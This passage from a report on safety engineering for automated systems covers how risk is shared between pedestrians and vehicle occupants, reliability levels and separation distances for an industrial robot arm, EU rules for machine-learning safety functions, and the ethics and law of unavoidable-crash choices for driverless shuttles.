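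The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported ratifying the global regulation but objected that the benchmark has no defined baseline or objective measure. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance wants measurable criteria for particular scenarios instead. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argues that regulators should evaluate the system as a driver and hold it to demonstrable, enforceable standards.

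The Alliance is right that two manufacturers could now define a careful driver differently and both claim to comply. But it also wants to replace an absolute ban on causing collisions with a test of unreasonable risk, which has the same problem unless somebody defines "unreasonable". A list of measurable scenarios would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer could pass every one and still drive badly in situations that nobody listed.

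The UN texts put more weight on reviewing the manufacturer's reasoning. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The assessor's judgement of what counts as careful therefore matters more.

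### Who gains and who loses

Total deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians and 80 people in vehicles. After it introduces automated vehicles, total deaths fall to 80, but pedestrian deaths rise to 30. The risk balance is positive because the overall risk is lower, yet pedestrians are 50% more likely to be killed.

In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) use "risk transfer" to mean moving risk from some people to others. They argue that anyone who does this must explicitly justify it, even if the overall risk falls. Their example is a vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting one. They compare this with compulsory vaccination, which saves lives overall but harms a few vulnerable people. Risk can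 also shift when the vehicle doesn't select whom to hit, for example if its sensors detect cars better than people.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder when the people exposed haven't consented to it. Menon and Alexander note that these people often don't know the principles behind the machine's behaviour, and suggest that in some domains certification should include an explanation of them. This would help people object, but pedestrians, for example, would still be exposed to the risk because they have to cross the road.

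The authority can keep the comparison with human driving and add criteria for particular groups. The simplest criterion is that no group's risk may rise. Menon and Alexander describe several "risk profiles", which are ways of balancing a system's separate risks while keeping the total as low as reasonably practicable. In one, *fairness in improvement*, designers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. In another, *fairness in outcome*, they try to bring every risk to a similar level, so they work on the greatest first.

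These profiles can also apply to groups of people. Suppose that pedestrians in the region spend 100 million hours a year near traffic and vehicle occupants spend 800 million hours on the road. Each of the three results in the table below totals 80 deaths. The figures in brackets are deaths per 10 million hours.

| | Pedestrian deaths | Occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 (2.0) | 80 (1.0) |
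| After, with a limit on the total only | 30 (3.0) | 50 (0.6) |
| After, with fairness in improvement | 18 (1.8) | 62 (0.8) |
| After, with fairness in outcome | 9 (0.9) | 71 (0.9) |

An engineer can't choose between these rows on technical grounds. The last seems the fairest to pedestrians, who already had the highest risk and create little danger for anyone else. Occupants could object that it gives them less than half the possible improvement. Menon and Alexander also suggest that fairness in improvement may mean keeping the risks in the same proportion as under human drivers. That would give 16 and 64 deaths, so a requirement that used the term would have to define it.

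Most people belong to both groups. Someone who spends eight hours in vehicles for every hour on foot would have a lower risk after automation even in the second row, because the safer driving outweighs the more dangerous walking. People who only walk would be worse off. They may include many children and people who can't afford a car, so the authority should look at who is in each group as well as at the group's average.

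Menon and Alexander also discuss accepting more risk in the short term if it will save lives in the long term. For example, early vehicles might raise deaths from 100 a year to 110 for three years, and improved ones might then cut them to 70. One year at the lower rate would offset the 30 extra deaths, but the people saved would not be the people who died. Menon and Alexander would require an explicit justification for this trade-off and would use the approach only to refine another profile.

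EU law already goes slightly beyond the total by requiring, in point 2.1.2 of Annex II, that the vehicle's strategy for avoiding or reducing the harm of a collision take account of how vulnerable the road users are. It doesn't set a separate limit for any group, so an authority that wanted one would have to ask for it.

A strict rule that no group's risk may rise could block a vehicle that cut total deaths from 100 to 20 but raised deaths in one small group from 1 to 2. An authority might allow such a vehicle if the manufacturer had tried every reasonable way to protect the group and had a plan to reduce its risk. Approval would be harder to defend if the manufacturer had not measured the effect on that group.

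Deaths are also too rare to be a useful measure for small groups. If 1% of the people the shuttles killed were wheelchair users, a fleet that met the EU's indicative figure would kill a wheelchair user about once every 2,300 years. A limit for wheelchair users would therefore have to apply to something more frequent, such as shuttles detecting them late or passing too close to them.

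## Making protective functions reliable enough in industrial robots

Once someone has set a limit on risk, engineers have to keep the machine's risk below it. They rely partly on safety functions, such as an emergency stop, which are meant to prevent or limit a particular harm. Factories have used safety functions for decades, and a single robot arm can show how engineers design one.

Suppose a robot arm lifts boxes from a conveyor onto a pallet at up to 1 m/s. About twenty times a shift, a worker walks up to remove a damaged box. The arm could knock the worker down or crush a hand against the pallet.

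### From risk assessment to a safety function

The integrator, the company that installs the arm, starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100. The integrator defines the limits of the arm's use, lists the hazards, estimates each risk and reduces those that are too high. It then repeats the process, because a new guard can create a new hazard.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot makers and another for integrators. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2025 edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the whole installation, and even a light arm with rounded edges is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

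For the pallet, the assessment might call for a safety function that stops the arm before a person can touch it and keeps it stopped until they have moved away. This function depends on a sensor, a controller and the brakes all working, so the integrator has to decide how reliable they must be together. ISO 13849-1 grades this reliability by performance level (PL), from a to e, and IEC 61508 grades it by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Both scales serve the same purpose as the ASIL ratings for cars.

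Analysts can choose a PL using a chart in ISO 13849-1 that, like the ASIL table, combines severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding the harm. A hazard that could cause serious injury and to which workers are frequently exposed requires PL d if they have a realistic chance of getting out of the way, and PL e if not. The required PL may therefore depend on how quickly the analyst thinks a tired worker can move.

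The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 leaves less to the analyst's judgment. Hartmann and colleagues report that it sets minimum levels for particular safety functions in a binding annex. Most robots need PL d or SIL 2, but PL b or SIL 1 is enough for Class I robots. These have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s, which the pallet arm exceeds.

### Dangerous failures per hour

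Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people. A fault that makes the arm stop unnecessarily doesn't count as dangerous.

| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
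| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | – | 4 |

(IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions that are needed less than once a year.)

If the arm runs 4,000 hours a year, a function at the worst end of PL d will fail dangerously about once in 250 years. A company with 1,000 such arms could expect four of these failures a year. The EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles is also a rate per hour, but of deaths, whereas the PL d rate includes failures that hurt nobody because no one is near the arm.

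### Redundancy, self-tests and shared causes

Suppose the sensor, the controller and the switch that cuts the power form one channel, which fails dangerously once in 100 years of continuous operation. That is a rate of λ = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only good enough for PL c. The integrator can add a second, identical channel, so that either one can stop the arm. The rate at which the whole function fails is then approximately

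(1 − D) × λ² × T + β × λ.

D is the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system's self-tests detect in time to stop the arm. T is how long the equipment stays in use, here 20 years, or 175,200 hours. β is the share of failures whose causes disable both channels at once, as in the earlier calculation for the shuttle's sensors.

| Design | Dangerous failures per hour | Range |
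|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| Two channels, no self-tests, β = 2% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Two channels, self-tests detect 90%, β = 2% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
| Two channels, self-tests detect 90%, β = 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |

Without self-tests, one channel can fail unnoticed for years because the other still stops the arm, which leaves the arm without a backup during that time. In the last row, shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, bring the function back down to PL d. Better self-tests would hardly help, because they don't affect the β × λ part of the formula. ISO 13849-1 addresses shared causes with a checklist on which a two-channel design must score at least 65 out of 100 points for measures such as separating the cables and using different technologies in the two channels.

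To reach a given level under ISO 13849-1, a safety function must meet rules about structure as well as failure rate. In a "category 3" design, for example, no single fault may disable the safety function. In an interview published by the controls manufacturer KEBA, *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, Markus Winter explains that the new edition no longer requires category 3 if the failure rate is low enough. This may make robots cheaper, but a second channel can protect people when the first fails for a reason left out of the failure rate calculation.

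### Errors in the design

All these figures concern random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. Parts of the same type fail at different times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate and add a spare.

A second channel does not protect against a design error that both channels share. Suppose a programmer enters the arm's braking distance as 0.015 m instead of 0.15 m, and both channels use this number. The arm will then stop too late every time somebody approaches quickly, even though every part works. Adding a third channel with the same number would not help.

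The standards deal with design errors mainly by regulating how people work. They call for written requirements, tests, and reviews by someone other than the programmer. IEC 61508 recommends stricter techniques at higher levels. Showing how many errors these measures prevent is much harder than calculating a relay's failure rate, so the number attached to a PL covers only hardware failures, which are better understood.

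Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition also requires checksums for safety settings, which reveal whether anyone has changed them. But if the programmer entered the wrong value at the start, such as 0.015 m, the checksum will not detect the error.

Such mistakes should show up during validation, when the integrator checks that the installed function works. For the pallet arm, a technician could measure the braking distance at full speed with the heaviest box, then disconnect one channel and check that the arm will not run. The standard's table of verification methods is now only guidance. The integrator must still verify the requirements but has more freedom in choosing how.

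### Fence, stop, distance or force

The integrator has four main ways to protect the worker, which allow people progressively closer to the moving arm.

A **fence** keeps people out, and opening its gate stops the arm. If somebody could reach the arm before it stops, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the gate to stay locked until the danger has passed. A fence works however fast the arm moves, and it can also stop a box that the arm drops or throws. It is the obvious choice when people rarely need to go in, but this worker would have to open the gate twenty times a shift.

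A **safety-rated stop** lets people enter the workspace but keeps the arm still while they are there. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), industrial applications usually surround the workspace with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when someone crosses it. This is more convenient than a gate, but the arm does no work while anyone is inside, even in a far corner.

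**Speed and separation monitoring** uses sensors to measure how far away the person is. The arm slows or stops as they approach and can resume once they have moved back, so it loses less time. The disadvantages are the cost of suitable sensors and the floor space it needs, since the separation distances can be large.

**Power and force limiting** allows contact but limits how hard the arm can press or strike. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard has limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes clamping, where the person can't pull away, from a brief blow after which they can. For a clamped hand, the limit in the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 was 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and for a blow it was twice that. These limits are based on the point at which contact becomes painful, which normally comes before injury. The decision to protect workers from pain as well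 as injury is another value judgement made in design.

Force limiting is the best option when a person and a robot work on the same object. It restricts the robot to low speeds and blunt tools, and the integrator now has to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts. Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping people at a distance will often remain better for faster work. That is probably true of the pallet arm, because the worker has no reason to touch it.

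### Working out the separation distance

If the integrator chooses speed and separation monitoring, the arm has to begin stopping while the worker is still far enough away. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
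|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the arm travels before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the arm travels while braking | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.10 m |
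| Z_d + Z_r | Possible error in the measured positions of the person and the arm | 0.05 m + 0.02 m | 0.07 m |
| S | Separation distance | | 1.06 m |

The arm must therefore begin stopping while the worker is still at least 1.06 m away. Most of this distance allows for the worker's movement before the arm stops, so halving the time the arm needs to react and stop would shorten the distance more than perfect position measurements would.

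Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formulas for this distance into Annex L of Part 2, a binding annex. The force limits are in Annex M, which is formally only informative. An integrator should take the current terms and default values from Annex L, because the worked example uses the 2016 version.

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the default when a person's speed isn't measured, but people can move faster. A worker running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m while the arm stopped, which would raise the total distance to 1.62 m. Motion and Mechatronics, a trade publication, reports that the related standard ISO 13855:2024 uses 2 m/s for some approaches to protective devices. At that speed the total would be 1.22 m. Committees have to weigh the risk to the rare runner against the floor space and production that would be lost with a larger distance.

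A slower arm can work closer to people. At 0.5 m/s with the same braking force, the distance falls to 0.66 m. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement with three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops. For the pallet arm, the reduced-speed zone would have to begin somewhat more than 1.06 m away, because an arm still moving at full speed at 1.06 m would have to stop.

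Faster sensors and brakes can greatly reduce the distance, but the inputs to the calculation need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m, before any allowance for reach or measurement error, for a setup with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. The calculation uses a braking distance of 50 mm, but a robot that slowed evenly from the stated top speed of 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds would travel 250 mm, which would nearly double the result.

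### What the arm does not need to know

As with the metro's platform doors, the calculation does not depend on who is approaching or why, so the arm stops for a thief just as it does for a worker.

Stopping a robot is almost always acceptable in a factory, but an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a pallet will keep the hand trapped. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move the arm without its motors, so that colleagues can free the person.

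The employer also controls who enters the workplace. *ISO 10218-1:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), the part of the standard for robot makers, does not apply to service robots in places open to the public or to consumer products for the home.

Measuring distance also misses some harms. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to address psychological stress from interacting with a machine. An arm that repeatedly swings towards a worker could frighten them all day, even if it always stops at the right distance. The integrator could slow the arm down or change its path, but would first have to ask the workers how they feel standing near it.

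### How protection fails in practice

*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* recounts a death in 1984. A man with 15 years of die-casting experience was operating an automated system in which a hydraulic robot removed the finished parts. The back of the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar and killed him. He had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

His case shows why standards rank training and warnings below changes to the machine. It also shows that a fixed safety bar can become part of the hazard if it leaves a person no room to escape. An analyst who considered only the gripper at the front of the robot would have missed that hazard.

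More recent data also point to crushing. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites analyses by OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, in which severe finger injuries, including amputations, were common in incidents with stationary robots, and pinching was among the most frequent causes. The data don't include how many hours people spent near robots, so they can't be used to calculate the risk per hour.

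**Bypassed guards.** If workers visit the pallet 20 times a shift and each visit stops the arm for two minutes, the company loses 40 minutes a shift. Somebody may then tape down the switch on the gate. Even an interlock that fails dangerously only once in 250 years gives little protection if someone regularly tapes it down, and its performance level (PL) doesn't reflect the tampering. The Machinery Regulation requires guards that are hard to bypass and that, where possible, let people do essential work without removing them. The second requirement may matter more, because people have less reason to defeat a guard that doesn't get in their way.

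A technician may have to stand next to the arm with the protection switched off to find out why it is dropping boxes. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to put maintenance points outside the danger zone and to make repairs possible while the machine is at a standstill. Work that needs movement is usually done in a special mode, in which the arm moves slowly and only while the technician holds a control. Switching to this mode must disable all other modes, so that a colleague who can't see the technician can't restart automatic operation from outside.

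Suppose the company starts using the arm for heavier boxes, and braking now takes 0.5 seconds. The worker can walk 0.96 m before the arm stops, and the arm travels 0.25 m while braking. The required separation distance rises to 1.48 m, but the controller still uses 1.06 m. No part has failed, and the old validation report is still accurate, but only for the old boxes.

The law may not cover this change either. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further measures, such as new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system. Heavier boxes might require only a new value in the existing control system, so the company needs its own rule for when to repeat the risk assessment.

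### Safety functions that learn

So far, the pallet arm's safety function has followed fixed rules. Suppose the integrator replaces the arm's distance sensor with a camera and software that has learned to recognise people. If the software keeps learning after installation, the function protecting the worker a year later may differ from the one the integrator validated.

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer must:

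- include in the risk assessment any changes in behaviour that it can foresee over the machine's life;
- set the limits of the safety functions, and prevent both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, including while the machine is learning;
- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space;
- make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, which have to remain available for a year;
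- make sure that people can correct the machine at all times.

The software may therefore learn to recognise workers in new uniforms, but it must not learn that 0.8 m is usually far enough. This distinction is sensible in principle but harder to maintain inside one learned component, where a change that improves recognition of one uniform could worsen recognition of another without altering any explicit setting.

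An outside body must also assess these functions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components of this kind among six categories that require third-party assessment. Ordinary devices for detecting people are on a different list. Manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

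The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a camera system that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one that was trained on examples before sale and has not changed since. The behaviour of such a system still comes from machine learning, and the integrator may find it just as hard to examine. A cautious manufacturer would ask an outside body before assuming that it can do the assessment alone.

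The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Industry groups asked in their *Joint industry position* for a delay of at least 24 months to the assessment rules for self-evolving safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the law in July 2026 but did not grant this delay. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August summary from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, still gives January 2027 as the start date.

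The amendment did change where the detailed requirements for AI will appear. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will no longer all apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, the quality of training data and the reporting of serious incidents.

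For up to about eighteen months, outside bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety functions before the detailed machinery requirements apply. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, once these are available. The British government expects few machines to be affected at present, according to a memorandum reproduced by the Department for the Economy. AI that only makes a machine faster or more convenient does not count as high-risk, so the pallet arm could use a learned program to choose where to put each box and a conventional safety function to decide when to stop.

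## Deciding what a vehicle should do when it cannot protect everyone

The pallet arm can nearly always protect the worker by stopping, but a vehicle in traffic sometimes has no such option. If a child runs out 5 m in front of the shuttle while a cyclist is riding beside it, braking may come too late for the child and swerving may hit the cyclist. Many people see cases like this as the best argument for giving machines moral reasoning.

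The argument starts from the fact that some collisions are unavoidable, because braking takes distance and other people make mistakes. In some of these, the vehicle can still influence who gets hurt, so no response is neutral, including braking in a straight line. We usually excuse a human driver who had half a second to react, but the manufacturer had years to consider what the vehicle should do and should therefore give an answer.

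As with the metro's tunnel fire, though, the answer could be a rule that people write beforehand. The argument shows that the vehicle itself has to reason only if crashes vary too much for any such rule, and people rarely defend that claim.

### Asking the public

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked people what they wanted such a car to do. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016, reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. All were US residents who took part for 25 cents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

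In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants were less keen on owning such a car, especially when they imagined their family inside. They also disapproved of a law that would require cars to minimise casualties. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his co-authors conclude that the law could increase deaths overall by delaying a safer technology.

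The effect on buyers may be weaker than this suggests. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred a car that minimised casualties, and that the average car carries fewer than 1.5 people. The result matters even less for the shuttle fleet, because the town buys the vehicles and passengers only decide whether to board.

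Answering a questionnaire is also very different from driving. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car and made them choose between two lanes with different obstacles. They also tested whether a pavement as a possible refuge, or having to sacrifice oneself, affected the choice. Participants generally spared the larger number, and the other variables had limited influence. Nobody was at risk in this study either, but the preference for saving more people doesn't seem to depend on the survey format.

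The best-known study is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and others. In each session, their website showed a visitor 13 scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes had failed, and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differed in species (humans or pets), size, sex, age, fitness, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The scenarios also differed in whether the car had to swerve or stay on course to spare a particular group.

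The team collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied by country. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

Critics have objected to many parts of the design. The visitors were volunteers, mostly young, male and educated, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. The website also told them exactly who would die, which no car could know. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that most people chose to treat both groups equally when given that option. This seriously weakens the case for reading the results as support for discrimination by age or status, because the original visitors did not have that option.

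A more basic objection is that popular preferences may be wrong. Awad and colleagues gave a reasonable answer in the original paper. They did not propose that governments follow the majority, but they argued that a government that gives children no special protection should expect to have to explain that choice when a car kills a child. The data are useful for predicting the public's reaction, even if they can't justify a rule.

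### Rarity, uncertainty and braking

Engineers have tended to find the subject exasperating. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that its cars had never had to choose whom to protect, and that if one did, it would usually mean somebody had made a mistake a few seconds earlier. He added that the right response was almost always to brake hard, partly because the car has the most information about what is directly ahead.

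True dilemmas are rare because several conditions must hold at once: every available path leads to a collision, different people are at risk on each path, the vehicle has enough control left to choose between the paths, and the sensors detect all this in time. The vehicle needs some grip to choose a path, but if it has plenty, it can usually stop.

If the shuttle fleet caused 0.044 deaths a year and one fatal crash in 100 involved such a choice, the town would have one such crash about every 2,300 years. A thousand towns with similar fleets would have one about every two years. The fleets might all run the same software, which would make the same choice each time. Bonnefon and his co-authors add that a car's software determines what it would do even in situations that never arise, whether or not anyone chose that response. The rarity of these choices is a good reason to spend most of the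 safety budget elsewhere, but the manufacturer should still know what its vehicle would do.

Chatham is often right about earlier mistakes. A shuttle that cannot stop for a child who runs out from behind a van was probably going too fast. But if a lorry runs a red light, the shuttle may have made no mistake, and a vehicle can rule out every surprise only by not moving. Even when there was a mistake, the vehicle has to respond to the situation it is in.

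A vehicle cannot predict with certainty who will die, and this affects which response is better. Suppose two people are in a shuttle's lane and one is on the pavement. If the shuttle brakes and stays in its lane, the two people might each have a 30% chance of being hit, because they can see it coming and step back. If it swerves, the person on the pavement, who is not expecting it, might have a 70% chance. Swerving endangers fewer people, but the expected number hit is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for staying in the lane.

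So a rule about numbers of people can give the wrong answer when the outcomes are uncertain. Comparing 0.6 with 0.7 still counts everybody equally and gives no extra protection to someone who was not in danger until the shuttle swerved. Uncertainty turns the dilemma into a question about how to share out risks, which is still a moral question.

**Priority of braking.** Braking reduces the severity of almost any collision, and other people can predict it. Steering also takes grip away from braking. In a simplified model,

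braking² + steering² ≤ grip²,

with all three measured as accelerations. On a damp road where the tyres can manage 4 m/s² in total, a shuttle that steers at 3.2 m/s² has only 2.4 m/s² left for braking. With a reaction time of half a second, its stopping distance from 25 km/h rises from 9.5 m to 13.5 m. If the swerve fails to avoid the collision, the shuttle will hit harder than if it had only braked.

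This is the strongest of the three claims because it gives the manufacturer a default that an assessor can test and doesn't require the vehicle to know anyone's age. But "brake and stay in lane" is still a moral choice, since it exposes people in front of the vehicle to more risk than people beside it. Hard braking can also injure people on board or cause a rear-end collision.

The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021) allowed a vehicle to switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only by prioritising braking over an unsuccessful alternative. The final regulation allows any such switch that the manufacturer can show to be safer, and gives braking as an example. This is more flexible, but it leaves the manufacturer to define "safer" when one option is better for the passengers and the other is better for people outside the vehicle.

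### What the law has settled

Germany was early to write rules for such cases. Its 2017 ethics commission put human life above animals and property. It held that no standard rule for a true choice between one life and another could be beyond ethical doubt. In an unavoidable accident, it prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting victims against one another. But it was willing to accept general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It also said that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

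These rules are somewhat hard to combine. Software that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid three, which looks like offsetting victims. One way to reconcile the rules is to distinguish a general policy, chosen when nobody knows who will benefit, from a decision about identified people in a particular crash. Anyone could be the one person or among the three, so the policy lowers everyone's risk, at least if people are equally likely to be in each position, which pedestrians on a pavement may reasonably doubt.

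Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this binding. The EU followed in 2022 with two clauses in Annex II of its regulation on driverless vehicles. Point 2.1.1.1 is worded very much like the German law. If there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the automated driving system (ADS) must not weight people by their personal characteristics. Under point 2.1.1.2, the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside it.

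The European Commission's 2021 draft had neither clause in its section on critical situations. It had a simpler rule that required a vehicle to avoid a crash if it could do so safely without causing another one. German officials asked in the margin how anyone would define "safely". Navya, a French shuttle maker, asked about a shuttle that could avoid a pedestrian only by risking a collision from behind, when hitting the pedestrian would cause more severe harm. The final Annex II omits the rule, and the two new clauses don't directly answer Navya's question. The Commission left both clauses unchanged when it amended the regulation in 2026.

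The clauses leave some questions open. The number of people in a lane is not a personal characteristic, so the EU seems to permit Formosa and Ryan's car, which counts the people in each lane. The second clause prevents a manufacturer from favouring the passengers but not from favouring people outside the vehicle. The first clause must also be consistent with point 2.1.2, under which the vehicle's strategy should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

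A sensible reading is that vulnerability means how exposed people are, so the vehicle may protect a cyclist more than a car driver. But a frail person is also more vulnerable than a strong one, and frailty is a personal characteristic. The first clause applies only when a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, so a shuttle could slow down more for children near a school without breaching it. The shuttle would probably breach the clause if it chose to hit an adult rather than a child because of their ages, as most Moral Machine visitors wanted.

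The UN's rules seem to be less specific. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an American law firm's account of the draft global technical regulation, quotes a requirement that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". This requires a manufacturer to reduce harm but doesn't specify whose harm comes first. Sidley mentions no counterpart to the two EU clauses, but its account covers only part of the draft, so this is weak evidence that the UN text has none. The question will matter more if enough countries accept the parallel draft, Regulation No. 185, which according to the United Nations would enter into force on the day of its adoption.

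The UN experts have also had to consider whose interests count. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a report of a May session at which an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a meeting in July. The draft already lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so a vehicle has to deal with a dog in the road either way, but the definition could affect whether the dog counts as a road user to protect or as an obstacle.

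### Testing the two clauses

According to the European Commission, the approval authority may test any requirement in Annex II. To check whether a vehicle weights people by personal characteristics, an assessor could start with the information that reaches the planning software. If the vehicle never estimates age or sex, it cannot explicitly weight people by them. But it does need to estimate people's size and speed, and small size is a fairly good sign that someone is a child.

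The assessor could therefore also run pairs of simulated crashes that differ in only one respect. In one version, the shuttle has to hit either a tall or a short pedestrian, and in the other the two pedestrians swap places. If height makes no difference, the shuttle should hit each about equally often across the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52%, the assessor would need about 10,000 runs of each version, which is feasible in simulation but not on a test track.

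A difference would not prove a breach. The shuttle might hit short people more often because it detects them later, as with the pedestrian detectors that miss more children than adults. The clause prohibits "weighting", so a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't cover poor detection. Children would still be at greater risk, and the authority would have to address that under the general requirement to avoid unreasonable risk.

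A planner with learned components is even harder to assess. If it learned from recordings of human drivers, it may have picked up their habits, including any tendency to protect themselves. Such a tendency would not be written as a weight in the code, where assessors could inspect it, so the simulated crashes may be the only evidence of it.

To test the second clause, the assessor can measure how the vehicle weighs risk to people outside it against risk to people inside. Suppose a simulated shuttle has two options. One carries a fixed 10% risk of killing a passenger, and the other carries a risk of killing a pedestrian that the assessor gradually raises from zero. A shuttle that gives the two lives equal weight should switch from the second option to the first when the pedestrian's risk reaches 10%. If it switches only at 30%, it gives the pedestrian's life a third of the weight of the passenger's.

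This test depends on its estimates of harm. If the manufacturer's model exaggerates how dangerous a crash is for passengers, the shuttle may appear to switch at 10% when it actually favours passengers. An assessor should therefore use independent injury data where possible. The software could also behave differently in crashes that nobody simulated.

### Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

A vehicle distributes risk long before any crash is unavoidable. Noah Goodall, an American transport researcher, argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that it is more useful to think about the ethics of automated vehicles in terms of this risk than in terms of unavoidable crashes. Elsewhere, he gives the example of a Google patent for a car that shifts sideways within its lane when it has a truck on one side and a small car on the other. Moving away from the truck makes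 sense for the people in the automated car, but it brings them closer to the people in the small car.

Johannes Himmelreich makes a related argument in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), which discusses ordinary situations such as approaching a crossing with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. These situations involve conflicts between values, such as safety and getting somewhere in reasonable time, and engineers resolve them for every vehicle at once. A software setting that makes vehicles pass cyclists too closely can therefore endanger cyclists across a country, rather than only those on one human driver's commute.

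Made-up numbers for the shuttle fleet show why this deserves more attention than the dilemmas. If each shuttle overtakes 50 cyclists a day, the fleet overtakes about 1.8 million a year. Suppose the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 million when a shuttle passes at 1.5 m and 1 in 2 million at 1 m. The fleet would then hit a cyclist about once every five and a half years at 1.5 m, and nearly once a year at 1 m. On these figures, the extra half metre prevents a collision well over a thousand times as often as the fleet has a fatal crash in which it could choose whom to hit.

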